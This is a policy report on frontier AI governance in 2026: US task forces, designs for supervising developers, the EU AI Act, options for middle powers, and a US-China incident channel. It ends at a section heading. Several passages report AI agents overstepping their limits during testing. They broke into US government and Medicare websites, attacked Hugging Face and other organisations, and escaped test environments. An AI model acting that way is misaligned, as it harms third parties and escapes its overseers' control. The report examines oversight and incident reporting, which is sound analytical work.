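On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to make recommendations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. He wants to make sure that companies act on their commitments, and the task force is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One example he gave was that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing.

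CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials set when they met the signatories on 3 December. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for their internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance. Outsiders can use these dates to check on progress, for example when a journalist asks each company in January who its auditor is.

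### Three designs for supervising developers

Amodei proposes embedding independent evaluators in each company, with nearly the same access as employees. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains that the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training. They could therefore notice a problem months before an auditor who sees only the finished model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

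Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, calls for mandatory third-party testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. As The Decoder summarises the plan, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

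Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a hybrid public-private regulator. The Economist, which interviewed him and has similar ideas, compares it to the agency that regulates American brokers and stock markets. This description fits the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms. The firms pay its fees, its board includes industry and public members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Hassabis expects other countries to sign up if the United States acts first.

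The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so FINRA can put a firm out of business by expelling it. Frontier developers may end up with a similar private body that lacks this legal power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to plan a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI", and Altman told his staff that the companies would have to create it without the government, according to Görgen. If no law required membership, a developer could leave whenever it disliked a decision.

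The third design comes from Dean Ball, an American policy researcher (not the Ball who co-wrote the paper on censorship). His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Participation would be voluntary. Developers certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The bodies would supervise whole companies, including models they use only internally, because Ball thinks individual models change too quickly to be a good basis for regulation.

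The appeal of Ball's offer depends on how much developers fear being sued. If courts rarely hold them liable for what their customers do, the protection is worth little. It also doesn't cover incidents like those of 2026, in which agents broke into websites without any customer asking them to.

If Hassabis's regulator copied FINRA, the designs would compare roughly like this:

| | Embedded evaluators | Hybrid regulator | Private governance bodies |
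|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Probably the developer | Developers, through fees | Probably the certified developers |
| Who appoints the supervisor | The developer, in Anthropic's voluntary version | A board with industry and public members | The government authorises the bodies, and the developer probably picks one |
| Who sees the results | The evaluators and the developer, plus anyone to whom they may report incidents | The regulator and the government agency above it | The certifying body, with the government overseeing it |
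| Who can stop a release | The developer, unless a separate government agency gains the power | The regulator, if the law makes membership compulsory | The developer, though releasing without certification would probably cost it legal protection |

### Whether developers would capture their supervisors

Regulatory capture happens when a supervisor comes to serve the companies it is meant to control, which can happen without bribery. A developer has the logs, the weights and the staff who can explain them, so an evaluator who annoys it may get less help or lose the contract. Evaluators may also hope to work for the company later. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling, and could try another agency if they disliked the grade. Ball's competing bodies could face the same temptation to be lenient, and he includes safeguards against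 a "race to the bottom".

A hybrid regulator for frontier AI might have only half a dozen important members, and if it expelled one, it could lose a large part of its income and much of its access to evidence. FINRA, by contrast, supervises thousands of firms and can survive losing any one of them.

Capture can also mean that large companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that give them a "moat". Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Ball's design is less open to this charge, because a small developer that can't afford certification could still release its models.

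Amodei's evaluators would depend less on what a company chooses to show them, because an evaluator with an employee's access may be able to search for a log that an outside auditor would have to request. That access doesn't help if the evaluator is afraid of losing their job.

Defenders of private supervision can also reply that a government regulator would need the same evidence from the same companies. Ball argues that traditional regulation would adapt too slowly, and that a single central regulator would be a poor choice for both political and practical reasons. But a government can at least require developers by law to hand over evidence, as the EU has done. Evidence can also come from other sources. Transluce found the intrusions into US government websites even though it didn't supervise OpenAI, and victims can report incidents themselves.

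The Pentagon dispute shows why a supervisor should also be independent of the government. Lin found that officials used a security power to punish Anthropic for criticising them. If those officials had also been able to choose Anthropic's evaluators and block its releases, they could have threatened its whole business, not just its military contracts.

A levy on all developers would stop any one company from withholding its evaluator's pay, but somebody would still have to choose the evaluators. Hassabis's regulator could choose them with some independence from both companies and the government if a law made membership compulsory and stopped developers and the president from dismissing its leaders at will.

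## What countries without frontier developers can do

Countries without frontier developers can set conditions on what developers sell them, keep a substitute ready, or withhold something that AI companies need. If these options work, these countries depend less on the holders of frontier AI than the argument assumes. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* warns that a country that relies on American or Chinese systems may face service restrictions, data theft and unfavourable terms of trade, while one that limits its use of them may fall behind economically and militarily.

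### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers based elsewhere to follow its rules if they want access to the European market. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 55 places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless a developer shows that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding that threshold. Developers must test these models adversarially, by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

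A voluntary Code of Practice details how to meet these duties. It binds only the companies that sign it, and signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can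 also restrict a model's access to the market.

For a developer with €40 billion in annual sales, the largest fine would be €1.2 billion. If a fifth of those sales were in the EU, the fine would equal 15% of its annual EU revenue. The company would be unlikely to leave the market over that, but it might risk the fine to avoid delaying a model for months. Losing access to the market would cost it more than the fine.

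### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The hardest questions concern incidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies about these incidents in October and sent further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers themselves don't always know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta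 a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

Some outlets already call this an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, but quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission has only sent requests for information.

The Act may not cover these incidents. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far it applies to models in testing, and the Act contains exemptions for research. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts reject the official's reading, a developer could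 keep its most dangerous model largely outside the Act by not putting it on the market.

The Commission also depends on the companies for evidence. Civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results itself (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen told journalists that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, but Schwab and colleagues think it does not require this.

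### Whether European rules spread

The Brussels effect is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide because selling one product everywhere costs less than making a separate version for Europe. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data to comply with it, and then had little reason to keep less protective systems for other countries.

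Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views on whether this will happen with AI. Christoph argues that AI compliance is easier to divide by market. A developer can sell the same model everywhere while giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum, and producing the second set of documents costs little. Christoph partly exempts frontier models, since future rules might require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda argues that the Code of Practice already works this way because its safety measures apply to the model, and that customising a model for each market is so expensive that signatories will use the European standard everywhere.

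Both could be right about different rules. Retraining changes the weights, and few developers would want to maintain two versions. If Brussels requires a test, it also covers the model that people use in Brazil, but the developer doesn't have to show Brazil the results. But a company can switch on filters in one country only.

There is little evidence that companies change their models because of the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice, but that doesn't show they changed their models, and as of early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly ordered either company to do so. The new classifier on Fable 5 shows that a safety change made for one government can reach users everywhere. But that change was made for the US government, which had blocked the model worldwide, while the EU can close only its own market.

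Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, is sceptical of using market access as leverage, mainly for political reasons, although he accepts that developing wholly separate AI products for one market is infeasible. He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing the Act, and that rules for foreign technology companies worked better when few people paid attention to them. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so any large fine could become a trade dispute.

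The Brussels effect can also work through legislation, when other countries copy a European law, but they have hardly copied the rules on general-purpose models. South Korea also uses a compute threshold, but sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds two other conditions. The 400-billion-parameter example model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have extra duties in the EU but fall below South Korea's threshold. Elsewhere, legislators have preferred the Act's other approach, which regulates AI systems by their use, such as hiring or medicine.

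### What twenty middle powers have enacted

In their August 2026 working paper, Schwab and colleagues defined a middle power as a jurisdiction with some weight in AI markets or rule-making but no developer that had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP by 30 July. France and Canada therefore qualified, although Mistral AI and Cohere build general-purpose models there. The researchers chose nineteen countries and territories across nine regional groupings, partly by which languages they could read, and added the EU. They warn against generalising from this sample to all middle powers.

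They searched official texts for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to act, whether the text was binding, and the consequences of a breach. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence. Claude helped find and code most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

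The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents and confirmed 205 cases where a provision was absent. Of the provisions, 85 (22%) are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of these. About half the jurisdictions have no binding rules of their own. The UK has 12 binding provisions, but none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The paper's abstract counts only the EU's.) Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions studied have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. The EU is also the only one of the twenty that legally requires developers to report serious incidents. The study doesn't cover the United States, where California's SB 53 requires large frontier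 developers to report critical safety incidents.

The study measures legal texts, which can be a poor guide to practice. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates risks its licence if it ignores the central bank's guidance. The researchers also built their categories partly from the AI Act, which favours the EU in comparisons, and they excluded defence and national security, so some governments may have rules the study doesn't count. These problems don't undermine the finding that matters most for dependence, which is that middle powers mostly regulate those who use models and rarely those who build them.

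### Joint conditions on several markets

Countries have more leverage over a developer if they require the same tests, because it may be willing to lose one market but not six. Suppose extra testing and audits cost a developer $300 million a year, and each of six countries brings in $100 million of annual profit before that cost. If only one country requires the tests, the developer does better to leave. If all six require the same tests, it has a reason to stay, because it still makes $300 million after paying for them. If each requires a different set of tests, also costing $300 million, the total is $1.8 billion, and the developer leaves all six.

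*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose joint conditions of this kind. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could require developers to pass safety tests before release and accept independent audits in return for access to their combined markets. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents. LaForge and Orr want a common agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

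Of the six, only the EU and South Korea legally required developers to evaluate their models at the end of July 2026. Brazil's legislature had been considering an AI bill for more than three years. India and Japan relied on guidance, and South Africa had no rules that Schwab and colleagues could count. A joint requirement by June 2027 would therefore need new laws or new purchasing rules in most of these places. Purchasing rules are probably quicker. Japan's government already requires suppliers of generative AI to complete checks before use and repeat them after major updates.

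Agreement could also be hard to maintain. The United States could offer individual governments earlier access, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) predicts that middle powers' differing interests and values will produce shifting groups instead of a united front. Brazil, India and South Africa are wary of Canada's attempt to lead them, according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. But the same article gives an example of joint pressure working. Trump threatened to seize Greenland and impose tariffs on countries that resisted, then settled for a security pact after European governments prepared counter-measures and financial markets reacted badly.

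One country acting alone has far less leverage. A policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 said that if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen" (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). Twenty countries and the EU have since signed a joint call for controls on frontier models, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the UK did not sign. None of the signatories has made access to its market conditional on those controls.

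### Data centres and open-weight models as insurance

A country can also prepare for a cut-off by keeping an open-weight model ready in a domestic data centre. The Economist recommends this to most countries, since they will need some local data centres for sensitive data anyway. It quotes Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, who asks whether a country's factories would still run if America cut off access to its models and data centres.

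The basic insurance is fairly small. Suppose a government wants a million officials to be able to use the 400-billion-parameter example model, each generating 20,000 tokens a day. At the speed assumed earlier, one chip generates about 43 million tokens a day:

Chips needed ≈ (10⁶ × 20,000) / (4.3 × 10⁷)
≈ 460

If the officials do all their work in eight hours, the government needs about 1,400 chips and roughly 3 megawatts of power. That is a small part of one large data centre, though hospitals, factories and private companies would need much more.

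Data centres take time to build. In India, a new one waits an average of three years for a grid connection, according to The Economist. Like Phillips-Robins and colleagues, The Economist prefers faster approvals to subsidies, because AI companies are already willing to pay for compute.

Open-weight models are a better fallback for routine work than for cyber defence, where being months behind the frontier can be decisive. The fallback also fails if an American cloud company runs the data centre and obeys a US order to switch it off. Even a locally owned data centre eventually needs new chips, which the United States could refuse to license for export, though the model would keep running on the old ones.

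Buying more American AI may also offer some protection. The Economist argues that a large foreign customer gives developers a reason to lobby Washington against a cut-off. Some developers might also promise a country the same models as American customers if it hosts data centres. Forethought, a research organisation, wants middle powers to insist on equal commercial terms, and points out that AI companies benefit from having more customers. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* instead recommends that a group of countries make a credible threat to switch to open-weight models. The two approaches can work together, because a developer has most to fear from losing a large customer that could easily leave.

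The Economist is much more doubtful about governments building frontier models of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and it thinks no effort with much less to spend would be credible. It also thinks governments are bad at risky research, citing Quaero, a little-remembered rival to Google that France and Germany announced in 2005. According to Reed, Leicht estimates that a joint frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, rising by $100 billion for every six months of delay.

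Supporters of a joint effort think pooling resources makes the cost manageable. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU start a club of middle powers to share research and development, including work on methods that might be cheaper than today's. *Digital swing states* cites Airbus, which European countries created by combining aerospace companies that could not individually compete with American ones. But an aircraft design can sell for decades, whereas competitors overtake a frontier model within months, so a late entrant in AI would have much less time to recover its costs.

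### Withholding Korean memory

A few countries control supplies that American AI companies need, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean high-bandwidth memory. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes how these countries could respond if the United States tried to stop them from building their own frontier model. They could threaten to slow or divert those supplies until it agreed to share chips. No government appears to have tried this, so its effects are uncertain.

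Suppose South Korea lost access to American models and responded by stopping exports of the memory used in AI chips. Assume that Korean companies supply three quarters of the memory Nvidia uses, that Micron supplies the rest, and that Nvidia has six weeks' stock. The stock would replace the missing Korean supply for eight weeks, so chip production would not fall until the third month. American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, whereas Korean users would have lost access to American models on the first day.

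After eight weeks, production would fall to a quarter of its normal level. That would badly hurt the United States, because developers need a steady supply of new chips to train larger models and serve more customers. But *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* predicts that Washington would respond to a rival project with tariffs, reduced intelligence sharing, a block on Nvidia's exports and restrictions on AI coding agents. Washington could use the same measures here. South Korea would also lose much of its memory companies' income, and Micron would have a strong incentive to expand.

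The threat is therefore more useful for preventing a cut-off than for reversing one. Leicht told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that owning such a bottleneck creates "some minimal mutual dependency". That estimate seems reasonable, because the dependency gives Washington a reason not to cut South Korea off, but not much reason to let Seoul decide how American models behave.

### Options in Africa, Latin America and South Asia

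The study by Schwab and colleagues includes seven countries in these regions. Their rules on general-purpose AI at the end of July 2026 were:

| Country | Rules |
|---|---|
| Brazil | 18 binding provisions on courts, elections and crime, and an AI bill before the legislature |
| Chile | One bill, before the legislature since 2024 |
| India | Nine documents, of which only the rules for online platforms are binding |
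| Kenya | A national strategy, a code of practice and a bill that would create an AI commissioner |
| Nigeria | One bill, with duties to assess risks and evaluate models |
| Peru | Prohibitions in a criminal statute |
| South Africa | None, after the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April |

The bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would give developers some of the strictest duties outside the EU. Two experts the researchers consulted said Chile's bill is unlikely to pass in its present form because the government that took office in March 2026 doesn't support it. Even if Kenya or Nigeria passed its bill, a developer might prefer to leave rather than comply. Brazil and India have larger markets, so they have a better chance of imposing conditions, particularly if they act together.

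All seven can regulate the organisations that use AI. Brazil's judicial council requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and a central bank could tell its banks what tests a model must pass. A recommendation from Chile's consumer agency led chatbots on Chilean commercial websites to start identifying themselves as AI. But sector rules have gaps. A duty to report fraud or a data breach doesn't apply when a model fails in some other way.

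Open-weight models are the easiest substitute for these countries to adopt, since a ministry can run one on a single server. A national reserve of compute would cost far more and depend on imported chips. None of the seven controls a step in chipmaking comparable to Dutch lithography or Korean memory. The Geneva Graduate Institute warns that access to compute increasingly depends on political alignment, through Pax Silica, which India has joined. A government that aligns itself with Washington to get chips may find it harder to impose conditions on American developers.

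Countries with little leverage of their own could also work through the EU. Kenya, for example, could classify serious incidents using the EU's categories and report them to the AI Office, which can question and fine developers that Kenya can't. Iradukunda, who suggests arrangements like this, warns that the better-resourced partner would set the agenda.

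## What the United States and China propose and have agreed

The United States and China host nearly all frontier developers, so an international rule that either government rejects would leave out many of the most capable models. The two governments disagree about whether such rules should exist, but in September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents.

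### The American position

The US government wants other countries to use American AI, but it doesn't want an international body to govern the technology. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration proposes exporting packages of chips, models, software, applications and standards to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. It also complains that international organisations have favoured burdensome regulation, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for surveillance. A government that buys an American package accepts its suppliers' terms, so the US can gain influence over the rules without negotiating a treaty.

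At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to the Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that humanity could lose control of its future. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios wrote days later that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. It may object partly because a global body would probably give China a say over American models.

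Trump has since made the export policy harder to interpret. On 20 November he announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he imposes them, foreign customers will depend more on data centres in the United States, and Washington could cut off their access more easily. Those customers would also have more reason to choose a Chinese open-weight model that they can run in their own countries.

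### The Chinese position

China's government wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, released in Shanghai in July 2025, is as much about development as safety. It calls for more computing infrastructure, cross-border open-source communities and help for poorer countries, along with common standards, risk testing and sharing information about safety threats. This appeals to governments that worry more about going without AI than about its dangers.

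China also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the founding members include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony, but the organisation is not part of the UN.

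The organisation's members promise to promote cooperation and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua, China's state news agency, does not mention the organisation having any power to inspect developers or set binding rules. Countries usually have to ratify an agreement like this after signing it, and in early December 2026 it was not publicly clear whether the organisation had started work.

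For now, the group matters mainly because its members might adopt Chinese technology and standards together. Brazil is an important member because it has a large market and has passed more binding AI rules than most middle powers. However, signing doesn't oblige Brazil to buy Chinese AI, and it could still join other countries in setting conditions for developers.

China's support for international governance also has limits. In September, twenty countries and the EU issued a joint call that raised the possibility of a global oversight body. Neither China nor the United States signed it, though China may have objected to something other than the oversight body. But supporting the UN as a forum for discussion is easier than letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, and there is little sign that China would do that.

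### The September 2026 agreement

Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They established an AI dialogue under the existing trade mechanism and held its first session during the talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The US also proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Both governments announced the results after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September.

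The two accounts agree on the main points but use different words. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet that Stan quotes, and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026):

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
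| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American term and that the two sides could discuss it further, according to *中美同意建立AI对话机制*, a report by Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. American officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference has little effect for now. It could cause trouble if one side later argued that it did not need to report an incident because the system involved was too simple to be a super intelligence.

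A more serious problem is that neither government has defined what counts as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The agreement is closer to American preferences than to Chinese ones because it is narrow, bilateral and outside the UN. When a journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, about this on 28 September, he repeated that the UN should be the main channel but said China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*. China gave up little by agreeing, since it can work through the UN and talk to the United States at the same time.

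Putting the AI dialogue under the trade mechanism assigns it to He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, who are senior enough to make decisions and already meet regularly. But they also negotiate over tariffs, and either government could suspend the AI talks to gain an advantage in a trade dispute.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This went further than September's agreement to exchange views, although companies could ignore the best practices.

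Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In the Chinese account, Xi called for better communication about safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. The agreement Bessent described would be a significant commitment, but it will be hard to hold China to it because only an American official has described it.

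The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails in case the United States lost its lead as a result. He didn't explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The dialogue was due to meet on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which was written beforehand. It is not publicly clear whether the session took place, and neither government appears to have announced any results by early December. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

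### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American developer's agent escapes from a test and shuts down the computers of a Chinese hospital. For the channel to help:

1. The developer has to notice and tell the US government.
2. American officials have to decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
3. Technical staff have to explain to their Chinese counterparts how the agent got in and how to stop it.
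4. Chinese officials have to believe that it was an accident.

The slowest step may be getting a company to report an incident to a government. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government about the June Medicare break-in until September, and a hotline between governments would have saved almost none of that time. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Jay Clayton's task force is considering such a requirement in the United States, though it wouldn't help if a developer failed to notice what its agent was doing.

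The two governments also need a shared threshold for issuing a warning. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Setting the threshold low could overwhelm officials with minor cases, but a high one could delay a warning until the damage is done. The governments would also need a rule for counting incidents. Nearly 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which a government could reasonably report as one incident.

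A single threshold might not be enough. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks a warning should quickly reach both leaders if either affected the systems that control nuclear weapons. A warning about a break-in at an online shop could go to technical staff.

Triolo suggests that those staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They would have to be on duty at all hours, able to read each other's technical reports, and permitted to share some information without waiting for a minister's approval.

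The need for secrecy makes this difficult. To protect itself, the hospital must learn which software flaw the agent used. But American hospitals may have the same flaw, and Chinese intelligence could exploit it before they fix it. The Americans can withhold the model's weights and the details of its training, which the hospital doesn't need. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two governments protect sensitive information.

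Even a prompt and detailed warning might not be believed. Richardson, an analyst at the market research company Counterpoint Research, says officials often can't quickly tell whether a state, an individual or an accident caused an AI incident (Lianhe Zaobao's *中美启动“超级智能”对话 美议员拟立法限制中国光模块*). A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Regular notices about small incidents would help, because each side could compare them with its own records and learn how honest the other usually is.

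### Whether to lead first and negotiate later

Some Americans want their country to build a larger lead in AI before it negotiates limits. They argue that a larger lead would give the United States bargaining power and, as Anthropic says in *2028*, keep authoritarian governments from shaping the rules. Critics reply that racing for that lead uses up the time and trust needed to reach an agreement.

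A lead gives a country some time to be careful. If American developers were six months ahead and paused for a year while their Chinese rivals continued at the same pace, they would end up six months behind. If they started with an 18-month lead, they would still be six months ahead. But a longer lead takes time to build. If Chinese developers progressed at two thirds of the American pace, the lead would grow by four months a year and take three years to go from six months to 18. Both countries' models would become more capable during those years, without any agreed limits.

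The effect of a lead on bargaining is less certain. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits that might keep it behind. A larger American lead might persuade China to compromise, but it would also give the United States less reason to offer anything in return.

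The history of nuclear arms control supports both sides. In 1946 the United States was the only nuclear power, and the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. The two countries agreed to restrict nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. They didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

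The best recent evidence for bargaining power comes from chip restrictions. The US Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that China needs to stop further export controls and should therefore "negotiate night and day" with friendly American officials. This pressure seems to make China more willing to talk, though mainly about chips.

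China has leverage of its own. In the months before a May 2026 summit in Beijing, the United States eased some controls on AI chips, while China suspended export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Chinese companies also dominate the market for optical modules, which connect the chips in a data centre by turning electrical signals into light, and American manufacturers can't yet match their output.

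The claim that an American lead keeps authoritarian rules from spreading is partly right. Chinese models refuse many more requests for help with peaceful politics than American ones do, so these refusals would probably be more common if the world used mostly Chinese models. But a lead at the frontier doesn't stop a school in Kenya from choosing a free model that is good enough. Price and access matter more in that choice, and new restrictions on American AI abroad would make both worse.

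Critics of the race can point to how it has already affected the talks. Trump's reluctance in September to accept guardrails is the clearest example of a government putting its lead ahead of an agreement. On the day that month's summit ended, four US senators proposed banning Chinese optical modules from sensitive government systems. After the November chip rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two governments kept talking, but each has reason to suspect that the other wants to use the talks to gain an advantage.

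Time may be an even bigger problem. The Indian Express column compares AI with cyber security, where a UN expert group first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. Talks later deadlocked, and the norms are still not binding. A negotiation that long would far outlast even an 18-month lead. A bilateral deal can move much faster. He and Bessent set up their dialogue in four days, though they only had to agree to keep talking.

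The case for leading first is therefore stronger for trade than for AI safety. There is no public example of China accepting a limit on its own models in exchange for chips, but the two governments agreed to create an incident channel when Chinese models were only about six to eight months behind American ones. Explaining why he had come to support guardrails, Trump said of super intelligence that "it may be too super", so fear of the technology may have influenced him more than an American lead did.

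## Proposals for an international agency that can verify

On 21 September 2026, leaders from twenty countries asked UN members to explore an institution that could help verify what frontier developers do without relying on their word. This was more ambitious than the AI dialogue that two other countries, the United States and China, announced four days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does this kind of verification for nuclear material, so people who want an AI agency often start from its example.

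### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

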